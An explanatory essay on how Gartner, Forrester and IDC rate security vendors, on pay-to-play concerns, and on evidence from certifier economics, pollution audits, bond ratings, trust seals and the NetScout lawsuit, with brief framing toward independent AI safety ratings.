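# What Analyst Ratings Did to the Incentives of Security Vendors, and the Lessons for Independent AI Safety Ratings

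## How analyst ratings of security products are made and who pays for them

Analyst firms sell research and advice on technology markets. Their main customers are organisations that buy technology, and the vendors that sell it are usually customers too. Gartner, Forrester and IDC are the best-known firms, and each publishes ratings that place the vendors in one market on a single chart. In cybersecurity, buyers use the charts to draw up shortlists and vendors use them in advertising. Critics say that vendors can pay for a better place, that vendors try to score well on the criteria instead of improving their products, and that the rankings favour large firms. Similar pressures may affect the ratings that several organisations now give AI companies for their safety practices and AI models for their behaviour.

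### Why buyers want a rating

Buyers cannot check security software as directly as they can check the sums in accounting software. According to Venture in Security's *Gartner, Forrester and cybersecurity* (2022), an essay from a newsletter on the security business, a team that buys a security product cannot easily be certain that it will work at the critical moment. Breaches are also an unreliable guide to a product's quality, because a company may go a year without one only because no capable attacker tried, or suffer one because its staff set up a good product badly. Security teams can stage known attacks against their own defences, using tools built on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but this practice was still at an early stage in 2022.

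The size of the market adds to the difficulty. Estimates of the number of security vendors range from 3,000 to 10,000, and many vendors make nearly identical claims in overlapping categories. An outside rating narrows the field to a handful. It also helps a security chief get approval from the finance, procurement and compliance departments, which have a say in the purchase. A famous rating can help secure that approval whether or not it is accurate, so strong demand for ratings is only weak evidence that they are good.

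### How Gartner makes a Magic Quadrant

Gartner's Magic Quadrant charts the vendors in one market by "Ability to Execute" on the vertical axis and "Completeness of Vision" on the horizontal axis. Leaders score high on both, Challengers mainly on execution, Visionaries mainly on vision, and Niche Players on neither. Lydia Leong, a Gartner analyst writing in a personal capacity, described the procedure step by step in CloudPundit's *The process of a Magic Quadrant* (2011). The account is old, but Gartner's recent publications describe the same basic procedure, with some later changes.

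A rating begins with a definition of the market and inclusion criteria, the conditions a vendor must meet to appear. Gartner's chief analysts decide whether a market merits a chart. Gartner's *FAQ* on the charts says the market should be established, distinct and viable. The schedule on Gartner's *Magic Quadrant* page now includes a chart of AI governance platforms from June 2026 and one of tools for evaluating AI agents, planned for May 2027.

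Gartner rated 12 vendors of endpoint protection, the software that guards laptops, phones and servers, in its 2026 Magic Quadrant, according to Spotlight's summary, *Magic Quadrant for Endpoint Protection* (2026). To qualify, a vendor needed at least 10 million endpoints under active management, with 500,000 of them in accounts larger than 500 seats. It also had to have taken part in at least two public tests of security efficacy in the previous 24 months, though no minimum result was required. The size thresholds keep small firms off the chart, whatever the quality of their products.

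Next the analysts set the evaluation criteria and their weights. They send both to the vendors about three months before publication, so every vendor knows what to prepare for. Leong said they do this early for fairness, because analysts who commit to the weights in advance cannot later adjust them to suit a favourite.

Gartner uses fifteen criteria. Seven belong to Ability to Execute:

- products and services
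- overall viability
- sales execution and pricing
- market responsiveness
- marketing execution
- customer experience
- operations

The other eight belong to Completeness of Vision:

- understanding of the market
- innovation
- business model
- product strategy, which Gartner calls "offering" strategy
- sales strategy
- marketing strategy
- geographic strategy
- strategy for particular industries

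Gartner does not count all fifteen criteria in every market. According to Spotlight, the 2024 edition for endpoint protection left marketing strategy and business model unrated, and gave market understanding and product strategy a High weight and innovation a Medium one. The weight for geographic strategy rose from Low that year to Medium the next.

Vendors then fill in a questionnaire, brief the analysts for an hour, and name three to five customers as references. Vendors naturally name satisfied customers, but the analysts can partly correct for this with what they hear from Gartner's own clients during the year. In *Understanding Gartner Market Coverage*, Gartner (2025) announced shorter questionnaires and a shorter production cycle, partly to spare vendors the effort. Rockhold, in *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence*, advised vendors that relations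 with analysts and reviews on Gartner's customer-review site will therefore count for more. In the new quadrants for emerging markets, vendors answer fewer than ten questions, and the analysts' own opinion counts for more.

The analysts enter a score for each vendor on each criterion, and a software tool draws the chart. They can move an individual vendor only by changing its scores. Each axis in effect shows a weighted total, so equal gains on two criteria of the same weight move a vendor equally far. In the 2024 endpoint edition, for example, a higher score for understanding the market helped a vendor as much as an equal gain in the score for its product plan. The analysts also choose the chart's scale and therefore where the dividing lines fall, so whether a vendor is called a "Leader" depends partly on that choice, although moving a line affects several vendors at once.

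Other Gartner analysts challenge the draft at a research meeting, and the authors sometimes change text or ratings as a result. Every vendor receives the graphic and its own write-up to check for errors, and may ask for a phone call. According to Leong, vendors "beg and plead" at this stage, and those that are clients call their Gartner account executives with promises or threats. Vendors can also appeal to the analysts' managers and to Gartner's ombudsman. Leong says the analysts change nothing unless the vendor shows that something is wrong or unclear. Managers and methodology staff do a final review before the report is edited and published. In theory, the whole process takes about four months.

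Keith Andes co-wrote Gartner's Magic Quadrant for IT service management software and now works for a vendor that Gartner rates. In *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant*, he argues that the chart shows how companies perform in a market and that neither axis measures product quality. For products, Gartner publishes a companion report called Critical Capabilities. He overstates the case a little, since "products and services" is one of the chart's fifteen criteria and carries real weight in security. But most of the others concern the company. According to Spotlight, Gartner's definition of the Vision axis includes a vendor's ability to "convincingly articulate logical statements" about the market, and how well those statements fit Gartner's own view.

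### The Forrester Wave and the IDC MarketScape

Forrester bases its chart, the Wave, on similar evidence. *The Forrester Wave Methodology* describes a process of about 18 weeks in which vendors return a questionnaire, give a strategy briefing and a product demonstration, and name reference customers. The analyst writes a scale for each criterion, scores every vendor against it and weights the results. Vendors see their initial scores and may object only on factual grounds. Forrester's *Vendor Review Policy* rules out appeals against the criteria, scales or weightings, which it treats as matters of opinion.

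The firms differ more in what they show the reader. Forrester lets readers of a Wave see each vendor's scores and the scales behind them. Gartner gives each criterion's weight as a word (High, Medium, Low) and shows each vendor's result as a dot. *Gartner details the MQ process* (2011), published on an analyst-relations website, calls the unpublished ratings and weightings a key difference from the Wave. *How Markets and Vendors Are Evaluated in Gartner Magic Quadrants* (Flewelling, Weaver and Black, 2024) sets out Gartner's full method, but only clients can read all of it. A notice on the abstract warns readers to treat Gartner's publications as opinions, not statements of fact. Gartner has also drawn this distinction when vendors sued over their ratings.

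Since 2024 Forrester has also marked vendors with superior customer feedback more prominently in the Wave. Its assessment of that feedback covers how satisfied the customers are, whether the vendor supplied as many references as Forrester requested, and how many of those references replied. A well-organised vendor can do better on the last two without changing its product.

IDC's MarketScape plots vendors by Capabilities and Strategies, sorts them into Leaders, Major Players, Contenders and Participants, and draws each as a bubble whose size shows market share (IDC, 2025). The reports include their method and scoring criteria in an appendix, as in the assessment of security services for US state and local governments by Yesner, Brooks and colleagues (2025). IDC offers the MarketScape to buyers as a purchasing guide and to vendors as a way to "support your marketing messages through unbiased,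 third-party content".

### Where the money comes from

Analyst firms earn money from both the buyers and the vendors of the products they rate. Buyers subscribe to written research and to inquiry, or private conversations with analysts. Vendors subscribe too, and many also buy advisory services, which are consulting on their strategy and markets. A vendor that likes a report can buy reprints to distribute to prospective customers. The firms also earn money from both groups through conferences. Investors are a third, generally smaller group of customers.

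Gartner's revenue in 2025 was $6.497 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

| Segment | 2025 revenue ($ million) | Share of 2025 revenue | First half of 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights (mainly subscriptions) | 5,073 | 78% | 2,584 |
| Conferences | 645 | 10% | 322 |
| Consulting | 552 | 8% | 261 |
| Other | 227 | 3% | 19 |
| Total | 6,497 | | 3,187 |

The company sold its Digital Markets business, a group of software-comparison websites, early in 2026, and the "Other" line fell to zero in the second quarter. Growth has been slow. Griffin (2026) reported for the financial site Ticker Report that third-quarter revenue in 2026 fell 1.3% from a year earlier, while contract value, the annual value of Gartner's subscriptions, rose 2.5% to $5.3 billion.

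These segments are based on products rather than payers, and none shows reprints separately. The best figure for the vendors' share is in Gartner's letter to shareholders for 2024, where technology vendors account for "a little under one quarter" of contract value. Total contract value was about $5.1 billion, so the vendors' share is roughly $1.2 billion a year. That amount covers technology vendors of every kind, including many that don't appear in any Gartner security chart, and excludes what vendors spend on conferences and consulting.

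Leong used an earlier version of this split to defend the ratings. In 2011, by her figure, Gartner took 80% of its revenue from IT buyers who relied on it to be neutral, and she argued that nothing a vendor could pay would be worth risking that. The argument is reasonable, because proof that Gartner had sold a ranking would put the larger income at risk. But buyers can punish only the bias they notice, and they pay for ratings because they cannot judge the products themselves. The company's overall interest also doesn't determine how an account executive behaves when a large client is threatening to leave.

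### Gartner's stated safeguards

Gartner states that it covers clients and non-clients with the same rigour, and that client status affects neither whether a vendor is included nor where it is placed. DiPerna (2019), an ombudsman specialist at Gartner, answered "nothing" to the title question of *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research?* DiPerna pointed out that any vendor can brief an analyst free of charge and that analysts held more than 12,000 such briefings in 2018. Gartner (2026) now puts the number at over 23,000 a year. But in a briefing the vendor only informs the analyst, and a vendor that wants the analyst's advice has to become a client.

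Both firms limit that paid advice. *How Gartner Experts Work With Vendors* (Gartner, 2025) bars analysts from discussing research in progress with vendor clients, telling them how to improve their positions, or commenting on their briefing materials. Clients also get no advance notice of planned research. Forrester's restriction is broader but temporary. While a Wave is under way, its analyst declines all client work on that market with the vendors being rated.

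Gartner's Office of the Ombuds handles complaints about independence, accuracy and timeliness. The office is part of the company, so it offers a route of appeal but not an outside audit.

Gartner (2025) states in *Why Vendors Cannot Withdraw From Gartner Magic Quadrants* that every vendor that meets the inclusion criteria goes on the chart, whether or not it cooperates, and that a vendor cannot withdraw because it dislikes its placement. If vendors could leave, the low ratings would tend to disappear, and vendors could use the threat of leaving as leverage over the analysts. Under Forrester's *Vendor Participation Policy*, a vendor that refuses the questionnaire or the briefing is likewise still rated, but it loses the right to review its scorecard.

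Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, although anyone can check the no-withdrawal rule against the published charts in a given case. The documents establish what Gartner forbids, but not how far analysts and sales staff comply. In a CloudPundit (2012) post, Leong asked vendors to stop putting pressure on account executives, which suggests that at least some vendors did not believe the official answer that staff follow the rules.

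### Four things called pay-to-play

People who call analyst ratings "pay-to-play" can mean any of four practices, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The most serious concern is **buying rank**, where a vendor pays an analyst firm to raise its score. Two vendors have sued Gartner, alleging roughly this. Venture in Security, which is critical of the industry's conflicts of interest, reported in 2022 that it had found no documented case at a top-tier firm, though it thought small firms might be different.

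**Buying access** means paying for time with the analysts who write the ratings. Gartner openly sells this time as a product called inquiry. Its effect on scores is less clear. Leong denied that client status matters, but added that a vendor's openness over the previous year generally helps it because analysts then understand the reasons for its decisions. She suspected that most vendors found it easier to be open in inquiry, under a confidentiality agreement, than in an ordinary briefing. A paying vendor might therefore score better without anyone selling it a score. Its rating might even be more accurate, but less fair to an equally good rival that the analysts know less about.

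Some firms sell advice on how to score well in analyst ratings. Gartner bans its own analysts from coaching vendors, but outsiders coach them. Everything-PR's *How to Win the Forrester Wave* (2026), a public-relations firm's playbook, recommends standing relationships with analysts, well-chosen references and a purpose-built demonstration. Some of the advice costs little or nothing. Leong published CloudPundit's *Specific Tips for Magic Quadrant briefings* for anyone to read, and endorsed the view of Richard Stiennon, whose book on the subject is *UP and to the RIGHT*, that vendors should prepare all year. Such help can make a rating more accurate if it teaches a good vendor to explain itself. It can also amount to criteria gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

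**Buying distribution** gets a vendor more readers without changing its score. Andes notes that most vendors on the service-management chart give the full report away under licence from Gartner. Forrester's rules for quoting Waves apply to clients and to holders of a reprint licence, while IDC's *Eligible Research Details* lets every company in a MarketScape announce its position if IDC approves. A full Magic Quadrant also shows the vendor's rivals, whereas the excerpt of the security-services MarketScape that Accenture distributes is described on its first page as featuring Accenture as a Leader. Reprints also give the analyst firm an incentive to produce results that some vendor will want to pay to circulate.

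### Two tests for a rating

How good a rating is depends on whether products or companies with higher scores are better in the respect that readers care about, and whether a vendor can raise its rating without raising its quality. Knowing whether anyone paid for the rating does not settle either question.

A rating can pass one test and fail the other. A score based on market share would resist manipulation because market share is hard to fake, but a widely sold security product may still stop fewer attacks than an obscure one. A questionnaire about security features might separate good products from bad ones quite well in its first year, while vendors answer honestly, and then become less useful as they learn which answers earn points. The first test requires a measure of quality independent of the rating, which buyers of security products lack. The second requires evidence of what vendors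 do once they know the criteria and how that affects their scores.

A rating is informative if it passes both tests, meaning that it accurately reflects quality and is hard to raise without improving quality. A rating that displays scrutiny but gives readers little information is performative. Sociologists use "performative" differently, to describe tools that change the market they describe, but "market-shaping" is a clearer name for that effect. A chart can be both market-shaping and informative if buyers follow it and it is right.

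## What theory and experiments say about assessors paid by those they assess

Security buyers seldom find out whether a rating was right, so it is hard to tell from security ratings alone whether vendors' money affects them. Other markets offer better evidence. Factory inspectors, bond-rating agencies and sellers of website seals have all taken fees from the parties they assess, and researchers have compared their verdicts with outside benchmarks. Economists have also used models to identify the conditions under which honest assessment is no longer profitable, though a model cannot prove that a particular firm misbehaves.

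### What a certifier chooses to reveal

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that examines products and reports on their quality. Sellers know how good their products are, but buyers do not. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and each seller decides whether to pay. Although the certifier never lies, in a broad class of such markets it earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and it can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

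A small example shows why. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers above 50 pay it and the rest stay unrated, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller, counting the unrated ones. Now suppose it sells a seal to anyone who pays, and buyers assume that a product without the seal is worthless. A product with the seal sells for the average value of $50, so every seller will pay almost $50 for one. The certifier earns nearly four times as much, although a seal that every seller buys gives buyers no information about quality.

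Some real certifiers publish very little. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, notes that product-safety certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically award a pass or a fail and keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the actual consumption. But Energy Star is a government programme, so seeking fees cannot be the only reason for coarse grades.

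*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) explains that revealing nothing also removes producers' reason to bribe a certifier, because the certifier then has no better grade to sell. But Lizzeri's model takes quality as given. When producers can choose how much to invest in quality, buyers need information to reward that investment. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier then raises quality, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would bring about. The certifier can reach its own best outcome with anything from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. Gartner's decision not to publish its scores is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest, though it makes the chart harder for readers to check.

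### Honest raters and selective sellers

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) asked why inflated credit ratings became a problem in the 2000s when issuers, the organisations that sell bonds and other debt, had paid for ratings since the 1970s. In their explanation, ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest. Each agency makes an unbiased forecast, meaning that its errors average out to zero, but the issuer can look at several forecasts and publish the most favourable one. This practice, called rating shopping, makes published ratings too high on average.

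If a product is worth 100 and two independent raters each report either 90 or 110 with equal probability, at least one reports 110 three times out of four. A seller that publishes only the highest rating therefore gets an average of 105, or 107.5 with three raters. If the product is so simple that raters are only ever off by 1 point, the average with two raters is 100.5, and the seller gains little by shopping for ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that complexity triggers ratings shopping because, as assets became harder to value, forecasts differed more and issuers had more to gain from choosing among them.

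Security products are also complex, but a vendor cannot suppress a bad placement by refusing to cooperate with Gartner or Forrester. It can still choose which report to reprint, so a buyer who reads only the reports vendors send will see a selection like the one in the example. A subscriber can look up the rest.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this selective buying in a market where agencies may understate risk to win business and some investors take ratings at face value. In this model, competition between agencies can make the market less efficient because it gives issuers more opportunity to shop for ratings. Lizzeri reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But Lizzeri assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from a missing certificate, whereas some investors in the later model don't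 consider what is missing. More analyst firms would therefore help sceptical buyers more than trusting ones.

### When reputation restrains a rater

In *The Credit Ratings Game* an agency weighs the fee for an inflated rating against the business it will lose if the inflation comes to light. Bolton and colleagues found that agencies inflate more readily when more investors are naive or when the expected cost to their reputation is lower. In simplified form, inflation pays when

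F > p × L

where F is the extra income from inflating, p is the probability of exposure and L is the future income that exposure would destroy. If F is $50,000 and L is $2 million, inflation pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 2.5%.

Leong argues that no vendor could pay Gartner enough to justify risking its income from buyers. The argument is strong for an outright sale of rank. If proof of such a sale would cost Gartner $1 billion, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $100,000, so any smaller payment would not be worth the risk. The argument is weaker for small favours, such as giving a large client the benefit of the doubt on "innovation", because outsiders could hardly detect them and exposure would do little damage. Reputation should therefore restrain flagrant bias much better than mild bias.

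Bolton and colleagues proposed both that issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating and that the agency be required to disclose every rating it produces. Advance payment keeps the fee from depending on the result, and disclosure stops the issuer from hiding results it dislikes. Gartner's rule against withdrawal already largely prevents such hiding by vendors that meet the inclusion criteria. Advance payment has no close equivalent for analyst firms, because vendors buy continuing subscriptions and can threaten to cancel them after an unwelcome result.

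### Effort moves to what the rating counts

A rater that nobody can bribe may still give vendors bad incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed the standard model of this problem to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output, which earlier theory could not easily explain. They argued that most jobs include several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for a worker's time, a larger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the neglected tasks are important enough, the employer does better with a weak incentive or none.

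A security vendor faces a similar choice. Suppose it has a budget of 100, spends x on real protection and spends the remainder on visible criteria, such as briefings, reference customers and features that look good in a questionnaire. Each kind of spending has diminishing returns, so protection equals √x and the rating equals √(100 − x). Sales depend on both:

Sales = (1 − w)√x + w√(100 − x)

Here w is the weight that the rating carries in buyers' decisions. The remaining weight, 1 − w, represents the ways in which real protection helps sales directly, such as trials and recommendations from other users. The vendor does best when one more dollar would add equally to sales on either side, which happens when

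(100 − x) / x = (w / (1 − w))²

| Weight on visible criteria (w) | Spent on protection | Spent on visible criteria | Protection | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94 | 6 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 69 | 31 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 69 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 94 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

As the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the rating quadruples and protection falls by three-quarters, even though the vendor hasn't lied or paid anyone for a score. A buyer who saw only the rating would conclude that the product had greatly improved.

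The loss is smaller if spending on visible criteria also improves protection. If it is half as effective as direct spending, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts protection from 11 to about 7, a loss of roughly a third. Better measurement helps more. If the rater in the original example based half of its score on a reliable test of protection, the vendor would spend 69 on protection at a weight of 0.8, instead of 6. Gartner requires endpoint vendors to take part in public tests, but taking part is itself a visible criterion, so the requirement produces this shift only if the analysts also use the results when they score the products.

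The figures are invented, but they don't affect the direction of the change, which follows from a fixed budget and diminishing returns. A vendor whose rating brings in more customers may also have more to spend on everything, which could offset some of the loss. Estimating the size of w in the real security market would require evidence about buyers and vendors, which the model does not provide.

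### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paid assessors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports.

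Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Plants that reported what they paid for an audit paid an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the existing one. The reform had four parts:

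- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

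Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. The results for airborne particles show that auditors had been cheating by reporting readings just under the legal limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. They reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors reported readings as legal about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did.

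The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors under the new system still reported particle readings in the band just below the limit at 39% of plants, while back-checks found such readings at 14%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firms reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group than at plants under the old system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

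Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the final audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very high readings in the comparison group enlarge the average effect, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

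An honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it, which explains why the dirtiest plants responded. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half faced a closure notice or the loss of their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses, because the same plants received the whole package. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without back-checks would let auditors take the money without doing better work, and back-checks alone would not stop plants from hiring lenient auditors. The bonus came a year later than the rest, and reported pollution then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. This suggests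 that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment is strong evidence that the package works, but only weak evidence about the effect of changing who pays the auditor.

It also leaves plants a way to game the audit. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A back-check would catch an auditor who invented a reading, but it might miss a plant that had prepared for the visit.

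### Bond ratings after a change of payer

The history of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. An improving economy or a general loosening of standards should have moved both agencies' ratings, so a change in the gap between them is better evidence that S&P's new source of income mattered than a change in S&P's ratings alone.

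Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's before the switch, but S&P's then rose until the two no longer differed. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points), which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only where the conflict of interest was greatest, in bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees and in bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

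A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) examined the same change and found that ratings paid for by issuers predicted default more accurately and promptly than ratings paid for by investors. The more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. Bonsall argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to nonpublic information. S&P might have been too cautious before 1974 because it lacked this information.

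Jiang and colleagues show that ratings rose when issuers began to pay, and Bonsall shows that this did not make the ratings less useful for predicting default. Both can be right about what they measured, but they disagree about the cause. The increase was concentrated among issuers that paid more, which fits a conflict of interest well. The increase among weaker bonds fits either a conflict of interest or better information, because agencies may learn most from private contact with riskier issuers. Leong suspects that vendors are more open with analysts in paid, confidential conversations, which is a version of Bonsall's argument.

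Later evidence is less favourable to the agencies. A comparison across types of debt, summarised in the Review of Finance, found that the agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to the type that earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which packages loans into securities, as from corporate bonds. This pattern fits a conflict of interest, but some types of debt are also harder to rate than others. Duflo and colleagues note that New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies in 2008 that required payment up front. This was half of the remedy Bolton and colleagues proposed. An up-front fee ends the bargaining over a single rating, but a disappointed issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

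### Paid seals on websites

Letting sellers choose whether to buy a seal raises a different problem, which economists call adverse selection. The sellers that least deserve the seal may be the most eager to buy it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this problem in the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known seal came from a company called TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on what applicants said about themselves.

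Edelman compared the list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. The sample was about half a million of the most popular sites.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
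|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

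TRUSTe's enforcement also looked weak. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. Edelman also traced the membership lists back to 1998. By his measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. But he judged the earlier members by their behaviour in 2006, so sites that had changed since they were listed could distort the trend.

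TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and that it sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a database error had put a third site on its customer list. The first objection has some force, because many of SiteAdvisor's tests concerned conduct that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, so a site could fail them and still meet TRUSTe's standard. Edelman argued that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever the rules covered. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

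The rival seal makes it harder to blame payment alone. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, charged up to $7,000 a year, almost as much as TRUSTe. But it examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 1.0% of its sites were untrustworthy (three of 287), a lower rate than among uncertified sites, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its checks were also slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It later closed to new applicants.

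*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's post about the study, identifies the basic incentive, which is that a certifier earns money for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. Visitors should learn to ignore a worthless seal, but if they learn slowly, or some never do, the certifier can stay in business for years on the reputation of its first, carefully chosen members.

### What carries over to security software

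Gartner gets most of its income from buyers, and vendors do not hire it to place them on a chart, so a security vendor has less direct leverage over its rating than a Gujarati factory or a bond issuer had. The vendor could still threaten to stop buying advice, conference stands or reprints. The S&P results suggest that any bias should be largest for vendors that spend a lot with the analyst firm and are near an important dividing line on the chart.

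The trust-seal result applies less directly to Gartner's ratings, because adverse selection occurs only when sellers can choose whether to take part, and a vendor that meets Gartner's inclusion criteria cannot opt out. The risk of adverse selection is greater with reprints, and with awards and certificates that vendors apply for.

The biggest difference between security software ratings and pollution audits or bond ratings is how easily they can be checked. A second inspector can repeat a pollution reading within days, and a bond rating can eventually be compared with whether the bond defaulted. Security software has no single measure like these. An analyst firm could still back-check many of the facts behind a rating, such as customer numbers, the choice of references or whether an advertised feature works. It could not back-check "Completeness of Vision" in the same way, because two honest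 analysts may disagree about a vendor's strategy. A biased opinion is therefore much harder to identify than an invented measurement.

Assigning assessors at random would also cost more. A pollution auditor can start work at an unfamiliar plant with standard equipment, while an analyst may need years to learn a market. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors must likewise learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year. They add that in a concentrated market, where each assessor has more reputation to lose, honesty may be more profitable even when the assessed firm does the hiring. But given recent American experience, they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight.

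Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, whereas a poor analyst rating only loses a vendor sales. That may be enough to make a vendor respond if it depends on buyers' shortlists. But a factory with an honest auditor could get lower readings only by emitting less, at least on the day of the visit. A software vendor can raise its rating by improving its protection against attacks, its customer references or its account of the market, and better protection may not be the cheapest of the three.

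## What court records show about paying for rank

Two technology vendors have sued Gartner over their places in a Magic Quadrant, and both lost. ZL Technologies, which sells email archiving software, sued in 2009, and NetScout Systems, which sells network monitoring tools, sued in 2014. NetScout's case is the better source on paying for rank because it lasted long enough for Gartner's internal emails to enter the record. Judges dismissed ZL's case before either side had to prove anything.

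### NetScout's complaint

In March 2014 Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for network performance monitoring and rated NetScout a Challenger instead of a Leader. NetScout had revenue of about $400 million that year, and its customers included banks, airlines and the US military. It sued Gartner in a Connecticut court that August, according to *NetScout and Gartner continue to spar over Magic Quadrant* (Hill, 2015).

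NetScout sued Gartner for defamation and unfair trade practices. Its complaint alleged that Gartner rewarded clients who spent heavily on its services and punished companies that did not. According to CMSWire's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant Pay to Play Model*, NetScout said it had not paid Gartner for consulting in the previous five years. Gartner replied that the complaint had no merit.

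The trial court refused to throw the case out in December 2015, as NetScout announced at the time, but granted Gartner summary judgment in September 2017. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the losing side, even reading the evidence as favourably to that side as possible. The Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the result in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020), which gives the fullest account of the facts. Because the judges had to read the evidence in NetScout's favour, a trial might have produced a version less damaging to Gartner.

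In that account, the Gartner analysts who marketed and delivered advisory services to vendors were also on the team that placed vendors on the chart. Gartner judged analysts partly on the revenue they generated, including revenue from those services. This weakens Leong's argument that no vendor could pay Gartner enough to justify the risk to Gartner's income from buyers, because an analyst may benefit personally from a sale while the whole company bears any damage to its reputation. But this incentive is not evidence that an analyst changed a score to sell advice.

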